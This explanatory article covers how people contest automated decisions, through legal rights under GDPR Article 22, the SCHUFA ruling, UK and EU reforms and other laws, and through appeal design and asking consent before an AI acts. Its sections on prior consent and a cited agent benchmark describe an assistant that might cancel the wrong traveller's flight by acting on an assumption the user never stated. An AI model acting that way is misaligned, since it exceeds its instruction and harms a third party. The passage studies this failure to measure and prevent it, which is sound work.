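# Contesting automated decisions: legal rights, design, appeals, and consent before an AI acts

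## What contesting an automated decision means

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes or largely determines, about a person or a task. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applicants, and governments to set or reclaim benefits. Contesting such a decision means arguing that it is wrong and demanding that someone reconsider it. People have long contested human officials' decisions through complaints offices, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts, and much of the debate is about how well those procedures work for automated decisions. AI assistants that book, cancel and delete things for their users have since raised another possibility, that the system asks before it acts.

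### A refused loan and a cancelled flight

A woman applies to her bank for a loan. A model estimates how likely she is to repay, the estimate falls below the bank's cut-off, and the bank refuses. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, and may never have seen or used the model.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the other case to test AI agents. A user tells an assistant to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva." The assistant's search returns one booking and a count showing that two match. If the assistant cancels the booking it can see, it may cancel the flight of a different Sophia Silva. The fault would lie in its reading of the request, which includes an assumption the user did not state, that only one booking fits the name.

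If the loan applicant thinks the bank got it wrong, she can contest the refusal, for example through a formal procedure called an appeal. If she accepts the refusal and wants a better answer next time, she needs recourse, which is a change in her own circumstances (such as paying off a debt) that would lift her above the cut-off. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting from seeking recourse by whether the person presumes that the decision may be incorrect or takes it as valid.

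Either way she will want an explanation of why the system produced its result, but the same explanation rarely serves both purposes. A common kind, the counterfactual explanation, states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan had her income been $5,000 higher. That helps her plan but gives her no reason to think the refusal was a mistake. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, observe that the counterfactuals useful for a challenge tend to concern things a person cannot change, such as race or age, which makes them useless as advice. They also note that recourse assumes a cooperative relationship with the bank, whereas a challenge is adversarial, since the bank may prefer that she not find the error. They set a fairly low bar for a challenge, requiring only enough evidence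 of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. Overturning the decision requires stronger evidence.

A refusal can be wrong in at least two senses, which Freiesleben and colleagues define. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's true features $x$ (income, debts and so on), and let $\tau$ be the bank's cut-off. The bank doesn't know $p$ and may not know $x$, so it uses a model's estimate $\hat{p}$ and the features on file, $\tilde{x}$, and approves the loan when $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$. The refusal is *normatively* incorrect if she would have repaid ($y = 1$). It is *epistemically* incorrect if $p(x) > \tau$, meaning that her true features warranted approval under the bank's own rule but she was refused because of a faulty model or a faulty record.

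Suppose the cut-off is 0.90 and her true features give 0.93, but a debt she has already paid is still on file and the model returns 0.86. The refusal is then epistemically incorrect, and the error can be traced to the outdated record. Suppose instead that her true features give only 0.85 but she would have repaid anyway. The bank has followed its rule, and her refusal is one of the errors it accepted when it chose 0.90. It has still misjudged her, but she will struggle to prove it because a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Both definitions take the bank's aims as given. An applicant who thinks the 0.90 cut-off is itself unfair is disputing the rule, and that argument is usually harder to win in an individual case.

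In the flight case, the user who gave the instruction holds the power and can use it earlier. Prior consent is the user's agreement to a particular interpretation of the instruction or a particular action, obtained before the assistant acts. The user does not have to show that anything went wrong, because nothing has happened yet. Under Zhao and colleagues' standard, the assistant may also act without asking if its search has settled the point, for instance by listing every match and returning only one, or if it tells the user about the doubt while the cancellation can still be undone (disclosure with undo).

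Prior consent protects third parties only as far as the user is careful on their behalf. The other Sophia Silva gave no instruction, and nobody asks for her consent. If the user answers carelessly, she is in much the same position as the loan applicant, and her only protection is to challenge the action afterwards.

### Why people should be able to contest

*(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024), a study of how American public defenders challenge forensic software, lists reasons from the literature for letting people contest automated decisions: fairness, accountability, individual rights, dignity and autonomy. For someone building a procedure, most of these reduce to finding errors, giving the affected person a hearing, and making the decision-maker answer for what it did.

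Courts have given similar reasons in cases that didn't involve computers. The UK Supreme Court's *Osborn (FC) (Appellant) v The Parole Board (Respondent)* (2013) concerned when prisoners should get an oral hearing from the parole board. Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law* recounts that Lord Reed agreed that fair procedure tends to produce better decisions, because the decision-maker receives all the relevant information and someone tests it. He added that a person with no say in a decision about him is likely to feel a sense of injustice, and cited research on the anger and despair of prisoners who saw the board's procedures as unfair. His other reason was that listening to those affected keeps officials' conduct in line with the law they are supposed to apply.

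The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn. A rate of zero does not by itself show whether people can meaningfully contest decisions. Reviewers with real authority may have checked every appealed decision, and each could have been right, or the reviewers may never change anything. The rate also leaves out wrong decisions that nobody appealed.

Of the purposes of appeals, finding errors suffers most when reviewers approve decisions without examining them, because the appeals then can't reveal mistakes. Honest review is useful even when the decisions were sound, because it confirms that they were.

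The value of a hearing is better supported, and Crummey (2020) gives the fullest argument for it in *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference*. Since 2015 a statute has required the High Court in England and Wales to refuse relief against an unlawful official decision if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the flaw, unless there are reasons of exceptional public interest to grant it. In Crummey's example, a council approves a shopping mall without consulting the residents, who get no remedy if consultation would very probably have changed nothing. He argues that the best defence of such a rule is a "narrow instrumental view" on which fair procedures matter only because they lead to right outcomes. He rejects that view because fair procedures also treat citizens as participants in their own government and express their equal standing.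 He claims only that the rule is unjust in this respect, and cost or delay might still outweigh the injustice in a particular setting. His argument also concerns the state and its citizens, so it applies less directly to a private bank.

If Crummey is right, a proper hearing has value even for an applicant who loses. That would hold even if every appeal happened to fail, but a hearing loses most of its value when no appeal could succeed. Lord Reed quoted an earlier judge, Lord Phillips, on the resentment a party feels when it is "impossible for him to influence the result", and an appeal before reviewers who never reverse a decision puts people in that position.

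Accountability and reversal can each occur without the other. A bank that must state its reasons to a reviewer is answerable to some degree even when it wins. Individual reversals may also leave a bad system untouched, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes. For four years the government matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raised alleged debts. Its letters pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the burden of proof lay with the government. Some people had their debts overturned at the administrative appeals tribunal on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, but the government kept running it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action. Many of those who received debt notices never contested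 them.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds a different kind of reason: accuracy alone does not make people accept a decision. He draws on research in which people accepted even adverse decisions more readily when authorities gave them reasons they could understand and a chance to be heard. But if acceptance were the only aim, a convincing but empty appeal would be enough until people saw through it. Abiri's own principle also requires accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress, which are a sounder basis for design than satisfaction scores.

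### What Australians told their government

In April 2019 the Australian government published a discussion paper proposing eight voluntary principles for ethical AI. Under one of them, contestability, anyone affected by an algorithm should have an "efficient process" for disputing its use or output. Lyons and colleagues, whose study includes Robodebt as an example, believed this was the first such framework to make contestability a separate principle. That gave them an unusual chance to see what organisations took the word to mean.

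The government received more than 130 written submissions and published 116. Lyons read all of them, noted the vocabulary they used, and then searched for seven terms, among them "contest", "appeal", "redress" and "compensation". Sixty-five submissions contained at least one of the terms, and she coded the relevant passages by theme. The submissions came from academics, public bodies, community organisations, individuals and companies, including Microsoft and Adobe. Most came from academia and the private sector.

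They disagreed about what contestability is. Some treated it as a democratic right, others as a tool for securing accountability, fairness or autonomy. But they broadly agreed that it protects individuals against more powerful decision-makers, and many wanted it to be legally enforceable, with remedies. Several worried about the burden on victims, including KPMG's Future AI Forum, which wanted organisations to look for harm themselves instead of waiting for complaints.

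Most of the submissions treated contestation as something that happens after the decision, through the channels that already exist for human decisions, starting with an internal review and perhaps moving to an ombudsman, tribunal or court, usually with a human reviewer. Only a few considered contestation within the system itself. The AI Now Institute suggested building due process into AI systems, and some health bodies discussed how clinicians could dispute an output while using the software. Lyons and colleagues offer several explanations for the majority view. Existing procedures may be the best available, or respondents may have preferred what they knew or been unable to imagine anything else.

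The consultation probably also encouraged respondents to treat contestation as something that follows a decision. The government's text already referred to a process for challenging a use or an output, and its accompanying toolkit offered "avenues for appeal". Five of the seven search terms also refer to things that follow a decision, so the search could have missed a submission that discussed override controls in other words. The finding is good evidence of how organisations answered that question in 2019, but weaker evidence that they had considered and rejected contesting a system from within. The researchers also acknowledge that the people most exposed to automated decisions were largely absent.

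### An appeal for the subject, or a system its users can question

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) name the minority view in *Designing for Contestation*, which distinguishes "designing for contestation" from "designing for contestability". Designing for contestation gives decision subjects enough information to challenge a decision and an effective process for appealing it, without requiring them to interact with the algorithm. Designing for contestability lets expert users explore a system, question its output and feed corrections back into it as they work, with the aim of making better decisions in the first place.

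At the bank, designing for contestability would mean that a loan officer can see which records affected the estimate, notice that the applicant has already paid the debt, and correct the error before the bank sends a refusal. Designing for contestation would mean that the applicant receives a notice, reasons and somewhere to send her objection. Both are needed. The officer may be too busy to look, or may overlook the same facts that the model leaves out, and the applicant often knows facts about herself that no officer does. But her appeal starts only after the refusal has begun to harm her.

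The roles can overlap. Hirsch and colleagues designed a system for evaluating psychotherapists in which the therapist was both the expert user and the person being assessed. Having an assistant show the user its reading of a request and accept corrections is also close to designing for contestability, though the user need not be an expert. This doesn't directly help the other Sophia Silva, who needs design that starts from the person affected.

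"Contestability" sometimes refers to the whole subject. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), for example, describes contestable AI as open and responsive to dispute throughout its lifecycle. This definition covers both kinds of design and more.

### The order of a challenge

Lyons and colleagues based their model of contestation on Australian administrative law, the rules people use to challenge government decisions. The submissions described a similar sequence. A challenge has five steps, and failing at an early one usually makes the later ones irrelevant.

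1. Right. Something must entitle the person to challenge this decision: a statute, a contract or the organisation's own policy. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, does so for certain solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Administrative law also asks whether the person has standing, which generally means that the decision affected her.

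2. Evidence. She has to learn that there was a decision and that she may dispute it, and then obtain enough information to say what is wrong with it. Twelve teachers in Houston, together with their union, won a court case on this point. The school district had used a statistical score to end teachers' contracts, and the company behind the score kept its method as a trade secret, which left the teachers unable to challenge it meaningfully.

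3. Filing. There must be a clear and affordable way to lodge the challenge, open also to people with little time, money or education. The Australian submissions insisted on this and gave almost no detail about how to do it.

4. Review. Someone reconsiders the decision. A merits review looks at the facts, law and policy and asks whether the decision was right, while a judicial review asks only whether the process was lawful. An applicant with a stale debt on her file wants a merits review. The reviewer may sit inside the bank or outside it, and it matters a great deal whether he or she can change the outcome.

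5. Correction. A merits reviewer can make a fresh decision, whereas a court on judicial review can only order the original decision-maker to decide again. The applicant may also need compensation, or the reversal of effects that the refusal has already had. Even a win may not last: *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), an analysis of real disputes over AI systems, found that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. The stale record has to come off the file as well, or the model will refuse her again the next time she applies.

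## Checking for a right to contest in EU and UK data-protection law

Data-protection law is the first place to look for a right to contest an automated decision in the European Union or the United Kingdom. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, binds banks, employers and most public bodies. The right to contest in its Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so a bank can remove it by changing how its staff handle applications. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with its own rules, and the EU institutions are working on a rewrite too.

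### Where the rule came from

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive contained an earlier version. Article 15 required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for instance as borrowers or workers. The exceptions were decisions authorised by law and decisions an organisation made while entering into or performing a contract. An organisation that used the contract exception to turn someone down needed safeguards, "such as arrangements allowing him to put his point of view".

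The GDPR added an explicit right to contest that the Directive lacked. It also added an exception for consent and tightened the one for contracts. The automated decision now has to be necessary for the contract, whereas under the Directive the organisation only had to make it while contracting. Much of the current argument in Brussels is about the word "necessary".

### Applying Article 22 to the refused loan

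Take the refused loan again, with the repaid debt still on the applicant's file, and suppose that no employee looked at her application.

The right to contest applies only if there is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads it broadly. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, has drafted a working definition in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers any conclusion, reached after analysis, that may influence what happens to a person or engage that person's rights. The guidance covers only UK law, but most of the words it interprets come from the GDPR. A system that only applies a simple rule that a human set in advance, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, does not make a decision.

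The bank's staff chose the cut-off, but the system has to evaluate the applicant's income and debts before applying it, so her refusal counts as an automated decision. If the bank automatically rejected all applicants under 21, the ICO's distinction might leave them with no automated decision to contest, because the person who set the rule had already made the decision. This is a weakness in the draft, since a crude rule can do as much harm as a model.

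The decision must also be based solely on automated processing. The GDPR doesn't define "solely", but regulators agree that a decision with only token human involvement still qualifies. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data-protection regulators until 2018, advised that human involvement counts only if it comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. According to the ICO, a decision can be solely automated even if a clerk typed in the applicant's income or engineers built the model. No bank employee considered her case, so the refusal is plainly solely automated.

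The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or status, as when an authority refuses a benefit or issues a fine. A loan refusal usually doesn't, because nobody has a legal right to a loan. But it can change a person's circumstances just as much, and the GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The ICO uses the same example and contrasts it with a video service's recommendations, which typically affect people much less. The ICO says an organisation that can't reliably tell which people its decisions will seriously affect should apply the safeguards to everyone.

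If these conditions hold, Article 22 forbids the decision unless an exception applies. The bank can argue that the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, that a law authorises it, or that she gave explicit consent. It would probably try the contract exception first, but this is harder to satisfy than it sounds. The Working Party advised that automation is not necessary if another effective and less intrusive method exists, and a bank can always have a person read a loan application. In the same guidelines, however, the Working Party accepted that volume alone can make automation necessary, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. A large online lender can argue from that example, but a small bank with forty applications a week would struggle to do so. Consent requires a real choice, so the bank would probably have to offer a human decision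 to applicants who refuse an automated one.

If the contract exception holds, Article 22(3) obliges the bank to provide at least human intervention, a chance for the applicant to express her point of view, and the right to contest the decision. She keeps these rights if the bank relies on her explicit consent instead. Under the GDPR's general rules on requests, the bank normally can't charge her and has to respond within a month, or up to three months in complex cases. If she says that she has repaid the debt, a person has to consider that. Article 22(3) doesn't entitle her to a reviewer from outside the bank, or to a loan. To find out about the model's reasoning, she has to rely mainly on a separate right of access, which the Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

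Article 22(3) doesn't cover decisions that a law authorises, which matter most in fields such as benefits and tax. The authorising law must contain its own suitable safeguards, so if a computer stops someone's benefit, that person must look in that law for a right to contest. The GDPR's preamble lists a right to challenge among the safeguards for every case, but a preamble can't create a right that the articles leave out.

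An organisation that bases a solely automated decision on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion, must also have explicit consent or rely on a law that serves a substantial public interest. It needs safeguards in either case.

If no exception applies, the refusal is unlawful. The applicant can complain to the regulator, sue the bank and claim compensation for any damage. But Article 22(3) does not give her a right to contest the refusal, because it covers only automated decisions that the bank was allowed to make. A bank that wrongly believes its refusals fall outside Article 22 will probably have no procedure for contesting them either.

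### A prohibition, or a right the applicant must invoke

Under Article 22(1) a person has "the right not to be subject to" these decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this bars the bank from automating its refusals unless an exception applies, or lets it automate them until an applicant objects. The difference matters most for people who never object, perhaps because they don't know that a computer refused them.

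The Directive had left room for both readings. Germany prohibited these decisions, with exceptions, while the UK's Data Protection Act 1998 let a person demand in writing that an organisation not make them about her. The GDPR's drafters kept the word "right" and placed Article 22 in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. They could have written an express prohibition, as in the directive on police data adopted alongside the GDPR, which requires member states to prohibit such decisions unless a law authorises them. Luca Tosoni argued in *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions* (2021) that the person has to invoke Article 22(1).

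The Working Party took the opposite view, and the list of exceptions supports it. An exception for explicit consent would have little point if an organisation could go ahead whenever people stayed silent.

In December 2023, in a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22(1) lays down a "prohibition in principle", which an organisation can break even if nobody invokes it.

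### When a credit score is itself the decision

The case, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21), began with a loan refusal much like the one above. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the proceedings as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase entries that seemed wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business customers made the decisions.

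The data-protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court held that the agency makes a decision under Article 22 when it calculates a person's score, if a third party such as a bank "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

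The Court read "decision" broadly, relying on the risk that a narrower reading would allow companies to evade Article 22. Under that narrower reading, SCHUFA's score would have counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, so Article 22 would not have bound SCHUFA. The bank generally couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. If a bank employee had made the final choice, the applicant might have had no right under Article 22 against either company.

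It did not set a threshold for "strongly". A bank that followed the score in 99 of 100 refusals would presumably qualify, and one that treated the score as a minor item among several would not, but much lending must fall in between. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous evidence, because loan officers who examine every file carefully will still nearly always agree with a score that is nearly always right.

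An applicant who relies on *SCHUFA* must direct her challenge to the agency, which then owes her human intervention. But a corrected score doesn't by itself oblige the bank to reconsider her application. The contract exception is also hard to apply to an agency, since the loan contract would be with the bank. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether a German statute on scoring authorised SCHUFA's practice, which would otherwise breach the prohibition.

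### An employee signs off each refusal

In a variation on the original example, the bank still uses its own model, but an employee signs off each refusal before the applicant receives it. If the employee's involvement is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the applicant has no right to contest it under Article 22(3). The applicant keeps that right if the employee approves refusals without meaningfully reviewing them.

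Under the ICO's draft criteria, the employee should review the decision while it can still change, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant facts into account. This has to happen in every case, and the bank should keep a record. Here is how those criteria would probably apply to different kinds of sign-off.

| What the employee does | Is the refusal still solely automated? |
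|---|---|
| Approves the day's refusals in one batch without opening the files | Yes. Nobody has considered the applicant's case. |
| Checks one refusal in twenty | Yes, for the other nineteen. |
| Reads each file but has no power to depart from the model | Yes. The employee can't change the outcome. |
| Reads a file only if the applicant complains | Yes. The review comes after the bank has applied the decision. |
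| Reads each file, understands the model's limits and can approve the loan anyway | No. |

The applicant loses the right to contest under the last arrangement, even though it is the most careful. Because an employee has considered her case, Article 22 doesn't entitle her to have it considered again, even if the file the employee read still showed the repaid debt. She can have the record corrected under Article 16 of the GDPR, which doesn't depend on automation, but the correction doesn't oblige the bank to reopen the refusal. She may also be unable to tell which row of the table describes her case, because only the bank knows how long its employee spent on her file.

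*SCHUFA* helps the applicant if an outside agency calculated the score. If the bank's employee almost always follows that score, the agency has made an automated decision, even though a person signed the refusal. The Court did not have to decide whether the same reasoning covers a score that the bank calculates itself. It would be strange if a bank could avoid the ruling by scoring in-house, but an applicant in that position has a stronger case if she argues that the employee's sign-off was a formality. A bank can avoid this dispute by offering everyone the same appeal, whether or not an employee signed off on the decision.

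### Articles 22A to 22D in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

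Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts into statute what regulators had already advised. The rules still cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. But if the bank uses no sensitive data, it no longer needs to fit its refusals into one of three exceptions. It can automate them on nearly any ordinary legal ground for processing personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Article 22B rules out one ground, "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes the law has approved in advance as in the public interest. The ICO explains that an organisation using that ground doesn't have to weigh the effect on people's rights.

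The old restriction still largely applies to sensitive data. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, an organisation may make it by solely automated means in only two cases. In the first, the decision is based entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation process. In the second, there is a substantial public interest in the processing, and the decision is either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law.

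Article 22C contains the safeguards. For every significant, solely automated decision based on personal data, the organisation must have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision;
- enable the person to make representations about it;
- enable the person to obtain human intervention from the organisation;
- enable the person to contest the decision.

Unless sensitive data played a part, the refused borrower has largely lost the argument that the bank should not have automated her refusal. But she no longer has to work out which exception the bank relied on to know whether she may contest the decision. Article 22C also covers decisions that a law requires or authorises, so on the face of the two texts, someone who loses a welfare benefit through an automated decision has a clearer right to contest it in the UK than in the EU.

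The rules still don't cover a refusal that an employee has meaningfully reviewed. But Article 22A requires anyone judging whether the review was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The ICO says this is because reviewers find profiling results hard to explain or challenge. *SCHUFA* does not bind UK courts because it was decided after the UK had left the EU's legal order, but judges may take it into account. The ICO's broad definition of a decision could cover a score that lenders follow, though a court might disagree.

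Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and whether particular effects count as significant. The regulations can also add safeguards or specify measures that don't satisfy the existing four, but they can't amend Article 22C. If regulations treated a quick sign-off as meaningful involvement, anyone whose refusal had received one would lose the right to contest it.

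The Act sets different rules for law enforcement and the intelligence services. A police force owes people the same four safeguards, but it can withhold them for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided it promptly reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gave no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. It therefore doesn't count if an official could have stepped in but didn't.

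### The Commission's proposal and the case against it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the EU's Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate legislation, the Commission aims for the package to simplify rules and improve competitiveness while preserving existing protections.

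The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. A significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, which are the same exceptions as today. The larger change is that the contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The bank would no longer have to answer the objection that an employee could have read the application. Under a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, it would still be expected to use the less intrusive of several equally effective *automated* systems.

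The draft recital gives legal certainty as the reason for the change, and the present test is unclear. A person can always decide on a loan, so a strict reading of "necessary" makes the contract exception almost useless to a lender. This uncertainty can also hurt applicants, because a bank that doubts whether it may automate has a reason to add a hurried human sign-off and claim that Article 22 doesn't apply. If it automated openly, it would have to give applicants the right to contest. The proposal would leave the wording of Article 22(3) alone but merge the article's first two paragraphs, so Article 22(3) would refer to exceptions in a paragraph that no longer existed. A court could probably work out what was meant, but the broken reference would work against the amendment's aim of legal certainty.

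In *Beyond Simplification*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-rights organisations, opposes the change. It argues that the new wording turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, which makes automation look normal. It objects most to the contract exception, because a bank could build its lending around a model and then cite that design as proof that it needs the model. Applicants would have to object afterwards. EDRi also fears that human intervention would become a formality, and it wants any change of this size to go through a full legislative process rather than a simplification package.

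The circularity argument is hard to answer. If it makes no difference that a human could have made the decision, a lender might have to prove little more than that it uses the system. The change from prohibition to permission seems less important, because the words "only where" would still forbid every decision outside the listed exceptions. Weak human intervention is already a problem under current law, and the proposed wording does not change the standard.

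The EU's data-protection bodies issued a joint opinion in February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted the law to keep the prohibition in principle and to clarify when automation is necessary for a contract.

### The Council's drafts and the Parliament

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported with approval that the first Council draft, of 20 February 2026, dropped the amendment and its recital. This would have left Article 22 unchanged.

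By 21 May the amendment had returned in a revised draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which restores the "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, followed by exceptions. Its recital keeps the Commission's main point that the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". The draft answers the objection about turning a prohibition into a permission, but the bank in the example would still gain an easier contract exception.

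Recitals guide interpretation but can't override the articles, so it matters which of the two contains such a point. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supports reform, objects that the Council is trimming the omnibus's legal text and expanding its recitals, which leaves more to the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform.

National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. SCL, a British society for technology law, summarises the position's changes to the GDPR, including those on pseudonymised data, scientific research and the deadline for reporting data breaches. The summary does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the Council kept or dropped the May wording during the five months of negotiation that followed. A lender planning its procedures should check the position itself, which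 the Council published on 22 October, before relying on either of the earlier drafts.

The omnibus could also affect challenges by changing the rules on access requests, which people often use to find out what an organisation holds about them. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission wanted to let organisations reject requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. An organisation might have used that ground to reject a borrower's request for her file if she wanted it to dispute a refusal. The October position looks safer for her because, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports, the organisation would have to demonstrate "an abusive intention", for instance a series of near-identical requests sent solely to cause it harm.

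None of this is law yet. The Council can't begin negotiations until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Parliament had not done so when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported on the October agreement. Relying on the privacy campaign group noyb, the article reported that most members of the centre-right European People's Party leaned towards looser digital rules, centre-left members wanted to keep the present ones, and far-right groups were increasingly opposed to the proposals. Until a final text takes effect, the existing Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* judgment determine whether a refused borrower in the EU can contest the decision.

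## Checking for a right to contest in other laws and countries

Many countries now give people some way to challenge an automated decision, but the laws differ in how much they specify and in what a challenge can achieve. In *The Right to Contest AI*, American law professors Kaminski and Urban (2021) offer a useful way to classify these laws and argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They model this right on due process, the constitutional principle that government must give people notice and a hearing before taking something important from them.

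### Rules and standards, procedure and substance

Kaminski and Urban place laws along two axes, one of which runs from rules to standards. Under a contestation rule, legislators or regulators settle the details in advance, such as what notice a person must receive, how she complains and how soon she gets an answer. A contestation standard "merely states that there is a right to contest", as they put it in a passage quoted by *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025). Someone else, who may be the company she is complaining about, fills in the details later.

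The other axis runs from procedure to substance. A procedural right gives her a way to object without specifying the grounds, while a substantive right also supplies the grounds, so she knows what she has to show to win. The two axes produce four archetypes, which Kaminski and Urban illustrate with existing laws.

Article 22 of the GDPR is a procedural standard, so it can cover a bank, an employer or a technology that nobody had thought of in 2016. But Kaminski and Urban call its right to contest "barely articulated", and Freiesleben and colleagues repeat the phrase. A bank largely designs its own appeal process, and its reviewer has no legal test for when to reverse a refusal.

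The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act shows how a procedural rule works. A copyright owner notifies a platform, which removes the material to keep its immunity from copyright claims. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the platform must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Each party knows what to do next, and a platform can process millions of notices this way, but it never has to decide who is right. It could lose its immunity by ignoring a valid notice and usually risks little by removing lawful material, so it has a reason to remove too much. Michael Goodyear contrasts this statute with American trademark law, where the courts require a platform to remove a listing once it has specific knowledge of an infringement but specify little else.

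A substantive standard gives people a ground for complaint but few procedural details. Under the EU's right to be forgotten, a person can ask a search engine to stop showing results about her that are, for example, no longer relevant, and the company must weigh her request against the public's interest in the information. Such a standard can cover cases that legislators didn't foresee, but it also lets a private company decide a question of fundamental rights. WILMap, a Stanford project on the liability of online platforms, criticised the GDPR's removal process for lacking well-tested checks against mistaken or bad-faith removals, and expected the process to be fairly opaque even to the person making the request.

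The US Fair Credit Billing Act, a substantive rule, defines what counts as a billing error on a credit card. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute one in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles (90 days at most). It must not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. A substantive rule protects the individual best of the four designs, but it depends on legislators being able to list the errors.

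A rule like that would help the loan applicant with a repaid debt on her file, because an outdated record is easy to define as an error. If she thinks the decision was wrong for some other reason, a fixed list of grounds may not cover her complaint, and she would be better off with a standard. An organisation designing its own appeal can combine the two by using fixed deadlines and a simple form but no closed list of grounds.

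### The case for regulating systems in advance

When Kaminski and Urban wrote, American proposals mostly used audits and impact assessments to govern whole systems in advance. There is a good argument for that approach. A regulator who tests a lending model before the bank uses it protects every applicant, including those who would never complain. An individual right to contest leaves the work to the person with the least information. It also tends to miss errors that show only in aggregate, since nobody can tell from a single file that a model refuses one group slightly too often. Keller (2022), in *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making*, similarly argues that courts struggle with harms that are large for society but small or varied for each person.

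Kaminski and Urban reply that they want an individual right in addition to advance regulation. An audit might establish that a model is right about 97% of applicants, but it can't show whether a particular applicant is among the other 3%. They also argue that challenges expose unfair or arbitrary systems by forcing decision-makers to state their reasons. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), writing about government decisions, likewise see challenges as a way to discover systemic errors. Kaminski's later *The Developing Law of AI* criticises the focus on impact assessments as narrow and urges regulators to use other tools as well.

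This is a convincing case for having both. It is weaker as a case for relying on individual challenges alone, as Robodebt showed.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have both required impact assessments and let people appeal adverse decisions. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, and according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) the 2024 act will never take effect. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the change as a shift from broad governance and impact assessments to disclosures, explanations, correction and human review. Colorado has therefore kept the individual rights but dropped much of the advance regulation that Kaminski and Urban wanted alongside them.

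### Eight laws compared

The table shows the legal position in late 2026. It also includes the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which matters more to someone who has been refused credit than most of the general laws do.

| Law and status | Who may use it | Which decisions | Must a human review? | Deadline | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law, Article 20 (in force) | Anyone whose personal data the organisation processes | Solely automated decisions that affect the person's interests | No | None for the review | Data-protection authority; courts |
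| Quebec: Law 25 (these rules in force since September 2023) | The person the decision concerns | Any solely automated decision | A staff member able to review the decision must be available to hear her | None for the review | Commission d'accès à l'information |
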